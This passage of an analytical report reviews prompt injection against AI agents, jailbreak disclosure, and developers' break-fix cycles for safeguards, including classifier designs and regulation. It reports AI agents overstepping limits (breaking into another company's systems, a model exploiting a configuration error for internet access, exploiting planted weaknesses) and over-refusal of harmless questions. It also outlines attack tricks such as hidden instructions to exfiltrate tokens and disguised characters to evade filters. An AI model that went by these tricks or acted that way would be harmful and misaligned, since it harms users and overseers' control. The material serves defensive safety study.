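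The search method limits what these surveys can establish. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections directly told the model to replace its current task, but they had searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That search would have missed injections written like ordinary office notes, which worked well in Nasr and colleagues' experiments.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, avoided this problem by searching for hidden text instead of particular wording. They studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where many projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports. Anyone can file a report containing text that the site does not display but an agent still reads. Among 142.7 million reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI agents. Two-thirds were messages from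 projects to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

The 43 attacks were rare but often well targeted. Nineteen were on projects run by large technology or AI companies, and nine used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only by reading the project's set-up. One bug report for Google's Gemini CLI contained a hidden instruction, disguised as a maintenance order, for the agent to copy an access token to a place from which it could leak. The most common aim was to steal secrets, in 19 attacks. Another 16 tried to make an agent do something for the attacker, such as promote their projects, and 8 tried to dictate the agent's verdict on a report.

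Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five current models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model that projects might choose to sort every new report, obeyed 8 of the 43. The other four obeyed none, although Claude Opus 5.5 often gave no answer, so it didn't do the legitimate job either. Removing hidden comments stopped every attack, but on GitHub this would also delete the messages that projects write for their own agents. The researchers therefore recommend removing hidden text only when it comes from outsiders.

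These replays show what the attacks could do, but nobody knows how many worked at the time. Security researchers testing a target may have written some of them. The danger remains, though, because 34 of the 43 attacks were still readable in November 2026, some in reports that maintainers had closed without deleting the text.

### How real attacks compare with laboratory ones

The known attackers mostly lied about who they were or what they wanted. The spies posed as security testers, and the people who wrote the GitHub notes posed as maintainers or system software. In another case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff on their political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the propagandist gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants,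 so the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

Nothing in these cases resembles the gibberish strings that GCG computes. Google also found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. One likely reason is that simple pretexts often work. Another is that laboratory search methods need a reply or a score after each attempt, while someone who plants text on a web page may never see how an agent responds. An attacker who uses a chatbot directly sees the replies, but hundreds of failed attempts could get the account banned.

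Real attackers adapt, usually by hand and in a few steps. One person on GitHub filed the same malicious request twice, disguising the characters the second time to get past filters. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report automated the process against security products, using AI agents to check whether the products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Biggio and colleagues studied this kind of evasion in 2013. The group could use a similar loop against a language model's safeguards if it needed to.

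Attacks split into harmless-looking tasks are harder to reproduce in standard tests. FAR.AI's technical requests had to be harmful whatever the user's purpose, which rules out most of what the spies asked Claude to do. A judge that scores one reply at a time would pass a network scan as routine work. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a provider would notice a campaign spread over many sessions.

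The evidence that attackers switch to weaker models is thinner. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Attackers may have avoided the better-guarded models, or tried them and given up. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period the report covers, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Anthropic also switches some requests itself, passing those that Fable 5's classifiers block to the older Opus 4.8. This is safe only if Opus 4.8 refuses those requests or can't do much harm with them.

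### What the records leave out

An attack enters these records only if someone notices it. Anthropic detected the espionage group because its activity was sustained, and a group that attacked only briefly might have gone unnoticed. Stolen keys make detection harder. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using other people's keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Developers also have no record of how people use open-weight models on their own computers.

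Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because they knew enough about each one to classify it. This selection probably over-represents users who did a lot before Anthropic banned them. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They interpret this as attackers doing more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

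Field reports usually leave out the number of attempts too. Suppose the publisher finds five readers who got the murderer's name from its chatbot and posted it online. If 50 readers tried, the safeguards are poor, and if 50,000 tried, they are quite good, unless hundreds of others succeeded and kept quiet. Like those five posts, field reports can prove that a kind of attack happens and show how it works, but they can't provide an attack success rate to compare with a laboratory's. The GitHub survey counts every item it searched, so it gives the share of items that contain an attack, but not the share of attacks that worked.

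### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Developers could learn about more weaknesses if outsiders had a good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outsiders mostly lack one. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

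They say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without permission. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies.

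After Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, but Anthropic pays nothing for it. Reporters may tell other affected companies and may publish their findings once Anthropic has agreed to the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for jailbreaks involving weapons, and suspect that cybersecurity came first because of government pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

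Any programmes that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI run for reporting security flaws exclude jailbreaks. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

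Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the reports themselves, often by secret rules. A company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. It may even prefer not to acknowledge one, because a written record could help someone sue it. Researchers face legal risks as well, since looking for harmful answers usually breaks a provider's terms of use.

The two authors propose that developers accept reports all year, publish their grading rules, let independent experts hear appeals, and share jailbreaks and repairs with one another. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies immediately.

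The longer-term proposal is for an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long repairs take. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. One risk is that an organisation holding working jailbreaks for every major model would attract thieves.

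Shared grading rules could also have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, in which the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point.

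### The case against publishing everything

Some researchers avoid these agreements by posting jailbreaks on social media. This gets a company's attention and lets other researchers check the claim. Published techniques also help testers such as FAR.AI, which drew on them for most of its attacks. But anyone who sees a working prompt for weapons information can use it until the developer repairs the model, and doing so takes less skill than exploiting most software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. For these reasons, they oppose publishing powerful jailbreaks before developers have repaired their models.

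How long researchers should wait before publishing an attack depends on how quickly developers can act. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the Amazon technique, and Microsoft needed about four months for EchoLeak. A waiting period of a few months, once normal for software flaws, would have left ample time for the first fix and barely enough for the second. Waiting works less well for open-weight models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a prompt will still work on those copies however long its publication is delayed.

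## Case reports of safeguards revised through repeated attack

A developer that receives a working jailbreak has to find out why it worked, change something, and check whether the change helped. Some developers have published accounts of doing this several times on the same system. These accounts are the most direct evidence of whether repairs last, but the company that made the repairs usually wrote them.

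### The steps of the cycle

Microsoft described a simple version of the cycle, called "break-fix", in a 2024 paper on its small Phi-3 models. A red team attacked the model, the developers wrote training examples covering the weaknesses the team had found, and the red team then attacked the retrained model. Later accounts add steps before and after the attack.

The developer first chooses which threats to test, because it can't test them all. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concentrates on people who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company is therefore interested in universal jailbreaks, since a trick that works on one question would not be enough for an amateur to complete such a project. Testers then build scenarios around the chosen threats and attack the system.

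Next, the developer confirms the findings and ranks them. Some are weaker than they look. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, several of the highest-scoring reports contained long, padded answers that had earned points from the automated judge because of their length. To rank the real findings, Anthropic has a draft severity scale, which it illustrates with a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

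Developers have to find out why a safeguard failed before they can repair it, and the obvious explanation may be wrong. One report in the same bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the filter had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Retraining the filter would not have corrected that error.

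The developer can then retrain the model, update a filter, change how the parts of the system fit together, or restrict the accounts involved. Restricting an account is quick but leaves the weakness in place for the next user. Anthropic expects to adjust a classifier within one to ten days and allows weeks or months to respond to attacks that require a new design.

After the repair, testers rerun the old attacks and then try new ones.

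### Known attacks and new ones

An invented example shows why testers need both. Readers have been getting the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer by asking for a scene from a television adaptation. The publisher collects several hundred of these prompts and trains its filter to block them. Its testers also write variants, which ask for a radio play or a comic strip, and attacks from new families, such as a request to compile the novel's index. Before the repair, each of the three kinds succeeded on 30% of attempts.

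| Attacks | Success before the repair | Success after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 30% | 1% |
| Variants of known attacks | 30% | 8% |
| New families | 30% | 25% |

The 1% comes from the regression test, which confirms that the repair worked as intended but is mainly useful for catching later failures. Suppose the publisher switches to a newer model and the known attacks start succeeding 12% of the time, while new families of attack stay at 25%. Something in the switch has undone the repair, and a test that used only new families would have missed it.

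The 25% is an estimate of how often attacks from new families would succeed against the chatbot. If 80% of attempts use known attacks, 15% use variants and 5% use new families, the overall success rate after the repair is about 3%. That mix is unlikely to last, because readers will stop using attacks that no longer work. If they all switch to new families, the rate rises to 25%, only five percentage points below what it would be without the repair.

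New attacks also become less useful as tests once a filter has been trained on them. After the publisher trains its filter on the index trick, that trick belongs in the regression test, and the testers need another idea. Fixed attack sets are misleading in laboratory tests for the same reason.

Real repairs show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations on it, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of attacks like the examples by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks unlike them by a factor of more than 15.

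Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red teaming, divided by date. Training a classifier on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although putting it into production could take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of hard biology questions, up from 17.9%.

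The later prompts were new to the classifier, so this is a better test than rerunning the ones used for training. But the people who wrote them were attacking the old system and had not seen the repaired classifier, so the 0.53% is closer to the "variants" row of the invented table than to the "new families" row.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The longest public record of the cycle concerns the filters that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should allow and block. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training writes harmful and harmless prompts and answers for each category in the rules. Anthropic then translates and rewords these, recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new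 threat, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

| Round | Human testing | Attacks that got through | Harmless traffic refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | about 4,720 hours | no universal jailbreak | about 44% of all traffic | high |
| Revised version, early 2025 | none before publication | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% |
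| Public demonstration, February 2025 | about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak | not reported | not reported |
| Redesign, January 2026 | about 1,736 hours | one serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | about 1% |

**The prototype** used one classifier on prompts and another on replies. The second had to work while the model was still writing, so it estimated at each token whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. Text that a user has already seen can't be taken back, and the training reflected this. If *s*ₜ is the classifier's score at token *t*, its prediction during training was

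p = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ).

The weight ω started at 0, so that every token's score contributed to training, and rose to 1 three-quarters of the way through. By then the prediction was the highest token score so far in the reply, which determines whether a live reply gets cut off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype over two months, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and paid out $95,000 in all. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 3,242 to 7,417 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval), but warn that relying on participants' own reports may have inflated the estimate. None of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine showed it answering more than six at that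 level.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic implicitly answers this objection with a simple model in its paper. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapons project needed detailed answers at ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates the protection the safeguards provide. Someone who fails at one step can rephrase the question or look the answer up elsewhere, and a person who already knows most of the steps needs only a few answers.

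The prototype's main problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks this much can be robust even if it is poor at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The revised version had a longer list of harmless categories, recalibrated thresholds, more varied training data and smaller classifiers. It also covered only chemical weapons. The new methods had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the original, broader subject matter, so better methods account for most of the improvement and the narrower subject for some of the rest. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in the table equals 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

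The evidence of robustness was also different. Anthropic tested the revision on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, some designed to get around classifiers, but no person had yet tried to break it.

In a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it announced prizes of up to $20,000, which may have attracted more determined attackers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

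Anthropic estimates that the four spent at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average. They also had an automatic grader, which a criminal would lack, to check whether each answer was detailed enough. On the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company could normally repair a weakness or ban a persistent attacker.

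Across all eight questions, the participants' jailbroken answers contained about 69% as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's answers, based on the sum of the average scores. On one question, the jailbroken answers were slightly better. Anthropic took the overall gap as evidence that jailbreaks damage a model's answers, but acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score.

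Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into service in May 2025. Before doing so, it reran successful attacks from the bounty programme. The prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the new version blocked 98.3%. This regression test used only known attacks, so it did not measure how well the classifiers would block new ones. A participant in the company's new bounty programme soon found a universal jailbreak. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic repaired the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

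Government testers found more weaknesses in the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of tests on several versions, before and after release. Anthropic gave the testers its design documents, models without safeguards to practice on, and the classifiers' scores. Some weaknesses were simple to repair. For example, early classifiers let a request through if it falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed it. But one universal jailbreak disguised the whole exchange so well that Anthropic decided to rebuild the system instead of blocking that one disguise.

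**The 2026 redesign** addressed the cause of such failures, the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with the exchange classifier, which read both together but used 50% more computing. They then added a first classifier that needed less computing and passed only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced this first classifier with a probe that read the model's activations.

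| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The system saves a lot of computation because the probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation of its own, and it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The second stage combines two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers more often miss the same attacks.

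Anthropic's 2026 paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an over-refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic that the earlier design refused in the same comparison. The paper describes a larger drop, 87%, by comparing the new rate with the 0.38 percentage points measured for the original system in early 2025. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

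The gain in robustness is even less certain. If the final system had been as weak as the earlier design, testers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The data can't distinguish the final system from the exchange classifier at all. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

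### Google and OpenAI train against their own attackers

Anthropic's rounds relied mainly on people. Other developers have tried to make the cycle faster by automating the attack.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and planned versions of its Gemini models. In the main scenario, an assistant reads an email from an attacker who wants it to send out private information from the user's conversation. Several added defences did well against fixed attacks but much worse once the attacker adapted. Google DeepMind then used successful injections to train Gemini 2.5 to carry on with the user's request. The training made the attacks less successful but did not stop them, and it did not noticeably reduce the model's general ability.

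Running the same attacks on several generations of Gemini also gave Google a kind of regression test for the model as a whole. The researchers found that more capable versions were not necessarily more secure, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will be as well protected as the version it replaces.

OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. In December 2025 the company described an attacking model it had trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act on it, and revise the draft before using it. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

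OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this kind and strengthened the safeguards around it. The updated agent detected the resignation email and warned the user. One repaired example is weak evidence that the changes work, especially against injections the attacking model did not generate. OpenAI compared prompt injection to fraud and said the problem was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

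OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 built on several earlier rounds of work. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step. The company had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every release since February. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and extended its coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red teaming. For Astra, it focused on training the model itself to refuse and on monitoring that can connect a risky user's separate conversations.

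Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. That figure does not separate old attacks from new ones, so it could be closer to the 1% or to the 25% in the publisher's table. The new wave of automated attacks was still going on when OpenAI described it on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later.

OpenAI also turned a real failure into a test. In July 2026, its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built simulated versions of the hardest tasks, with tempting security weaknesses around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to exploit those weaknesses in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test examines a model's own conduct and involves no attacker, but developers could handle injections the same way, by recreating a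 real incident and testing every later version on it.

OpenAI expected the stronger safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and said this was more friction than it ultimately wanted. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" made the system switch the user to a weaker model. Within days, Fable answered the question normally. Over-refusals therefore need regression tests too. A developer can keep a permanent list of wrongly blocked questions and check that later repairs don't block them again.

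### An old jailbreak on a new model

The cycle doesn't help a developer that skips the last steps. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without changing it. It took about 15 minutes to get working and succeeded on every request.

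Two attacks that the researchers developed themselves, in about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, but in this case the developer had not taken even this minimal step. A regression test containing one famous prompt would have caught the failure before release.

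Struppek and colleagues emphasise that nobody can repair open-weight models after people have downloaded them. That makes testing before release more important, but it doesn't fully explain this case. The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. DeepSeek also had the chance to train the weakness away when it made the new model. The study can't establish whether the company tried and failed or never tried.

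### Whether repeated rounds converge

Repairs converge in a useful sense if each round leaves fewer weaknesses and makes the next weakness harder to find. The effort that a new attack takes is evidence of this, and by that measure some systems have clearly improved. UK AISI needed minutes to break one model in 2025 and hours to break a later one. A falling success rate on known attacks is not evidence of convergence, since almost any repair will produce it.

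For the constitutional classifiers, the record is too short to show a trend. Testing found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours during the public demonstration, and none in 1,736 hours on the redesign. If jailbreaks had turned up at the same rate on the redesign, there would still have been about a 63% chance of finding none in that time.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack that beat the classifiers of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies then added measures against it. Three months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the same method still got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of cases. They tested the classifier on one exchange at a time, so their figures would not reflect a defence that looks for suspicious patterns across many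 requests, which UK AISI recommends. The result suggests that retraining the same filter has limits, and that the next useful repair may have to be elsewhere in the system.

A safeguard can also weaken without anyone changing it. In 2025, Anthropic relied on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse, which would reduce the danger from any that got through. Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, measured that loss with 28 jailbreaks on harmless science questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The researchers advise developers to stop relying on this loss. A developer's filters could pass every regression test and its system could still be less safe than a year earlier, because the same jailbreak now yields better answers.

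When Anthropic introduced the 2025 safeguards, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to keep improving the system in response. In its safeguards report, Anthropic predicts that an effective universal jailbreak will be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Given that prediction, a more practical way to judge the cycle is by the share of time that a public jailbreak is available. Suppose a new one appears, on average, 30 days after the developer repaired the last. If each repair takes five days, a jailbreak is available for 5 days in every 35, or one day in seven. Cutting the repair time to one day reduces that to one day in 31. Stronger safeguards that doubled the 30-day gap, with repairs still taking five days, would reduce it to one day in 13. A developer can therefore make real progress by repairing faster, even if attackers keep finding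 new jailbreaks. This calculation leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, which can stay open much longer.

Outsiders have little say over how quickly companies repair their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables and give no guarantee of acting on them.

Most of these accounts also lack a comparison group. If a repaired system withstands more hours of attack than its predecessor, the cause may be the repair or a change in the testers, questions or prizes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, more than most developers have, but changed the questions and payments along the way. Companies also choose what to publish, and one whose repairs had failed would have little reason to write about it. Outsiders reported the clearest failure among these cases, DeepSeek's.

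A fairer test would be relatively simple. The developer would keep a copy of the unrepaired system, randomly assign testers to the old or new version without telling them which they had, and give everyone the same questions, rewards and time. The difference between the groups' results would measure the effect of the repair. This would require twice as much testing, half of it on a system the developer already knows how to break.

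## How policies, standards and laws place the cycle in a model's life

Developers can attack and repair a model at any time, but laws, standards and company policies call for tests at particular moments, such as before a release or after a serious incident. Some of these tests are required by law, some are promised by companies that can change their promises, and others are only recommended.

Suppose a large Californian company develops a new model and sells access to it in Europe. The publisher of the crime series builds two products on it, the chatbot for readers and a tool that ranks job applicants. Different rules apply to the company and to each product.

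| Text | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Providers of high-risk systems, such as the tool that ranks applicants |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with Article 55 | Developers that sign it |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law | Large developers of the most advanced models |
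| Guidance from NIST, ETSI and OWASP | Voluntary | Anyone who builds or runs an AI system |

### What the laws require

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models to find and reduce systemic risks, and the evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. The article doesn't specify how skilled the attackers must be or how long they must try.

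The July 2025 code of practice is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They must also assess whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people can get around them, and how well they are likely to hold up in future. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators without success. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but Article 55 still binds companies that don't sign, and they must find another way to show that they comply.

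Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist several kinds of attack, including model evasion, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An instruction that a job applicant hides in a CV to get a top ranking would fit that description. The article does not cover a reader's trick to make the publisher's chatbot name the murderer, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. These rules were originally due to apply to recruitment tools from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

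California's law centrally requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The developer sets its own thresholds, but once it has published them, breaking its framework also breaks the law, so a voluntary promise can become binding.

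OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under the Californian law and a public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. It covers severe harms, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. An injection that steals one reader's email address is far below that level, so most of the attacks on agents described earlier are outside the framework's scope. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for its decisions, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

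### Design and training

At the design stage there is no model to attack, so the developer's main task is to decide which attackers to plan for. OpenAI identifies four areas of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons, it defines three tiers of capability. A model reaches the middle weapons tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

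OpenAI has no comparable public scale for safeguards. Its framework requires safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours they must withstand attack. Its staff can therefore agree on how dangerous a model is but disagree about whether the model's filters are adequate.

The publisher also has to plan. The voluntary guide from OWASP AI Exchange divides testing into eight steps, and four of them come before any attack: setting objectives, studying the system, identifying threats and writing scenarios. Testers then run the attacks, assess the risks, repair the most important weaknesses and retest. The guide advises them to decide in advance how much of the system they must cover, and to report anything they didn't test as a finding. If nobody has attacked the chatbot through the fan reviews it reads, the publisher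 should learn this from the report instead of assuming the reviews are safe.

A rise in the model's capability is the main trigger for stronger safeguards during training. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, a model with "High" capability needs effective safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

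GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in the Critical category, for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

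In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

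OpenAI and Anthropic have recently interrupted or delayed training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Neither interruption concerned jailbreaks, but both show that a company can decide for itself to stop work well before a release.

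### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees can use the model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from employees' use of the model. Outside testers also attack the protections against misuse.

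This order lets OpenAI look for problems among a few thousand known users before millions of strangers use the model. Employees are poor substitutes for attackers, though, because few have a reason to spend a week trying to get instructions for a weapon.

OpenAI's framework treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. The company also sometimes assumes a model has crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. Tests of safeguards need similar caution. If a red team finds no universal jailbreak in one week, a better team with two weeks might still find one.

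Under the framework, OpenAI "may" ask independent experts to test its safeguards or advise on a release. This leaves OpenAI more freedom than the EU code, which makes outside evaluation the normal rule. The code's requirements still apply to OpenAI's models in Europe.

The developer's tests do not cover the instructions, manuscript and feed of fan reviews that the publisher has added, any of which could create a new weakness. OWASP's guide advises sending attacks through the complete system, with its filters in place. A test fails if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The testers should assume that attackers already know the attack, and shouldn't dismiss a severe result just because it is rare. If an attack succeeds but also sets off an alarm, they can consider how quickly someone would respond.

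The publisher could also use other voluntary guidance. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which supplements its general framework for managing AI risk, suggests red teaming to check resistance to prompt injection. ETSI, a European standards body, issued baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 that call for testing by both the developer and the organisation that runs the system. None of these documents prevents the publisher from launching an untested chatbot unless a customer's contract or a later law makes it compulsory to follow them.

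### What outside evaluators can see and publish

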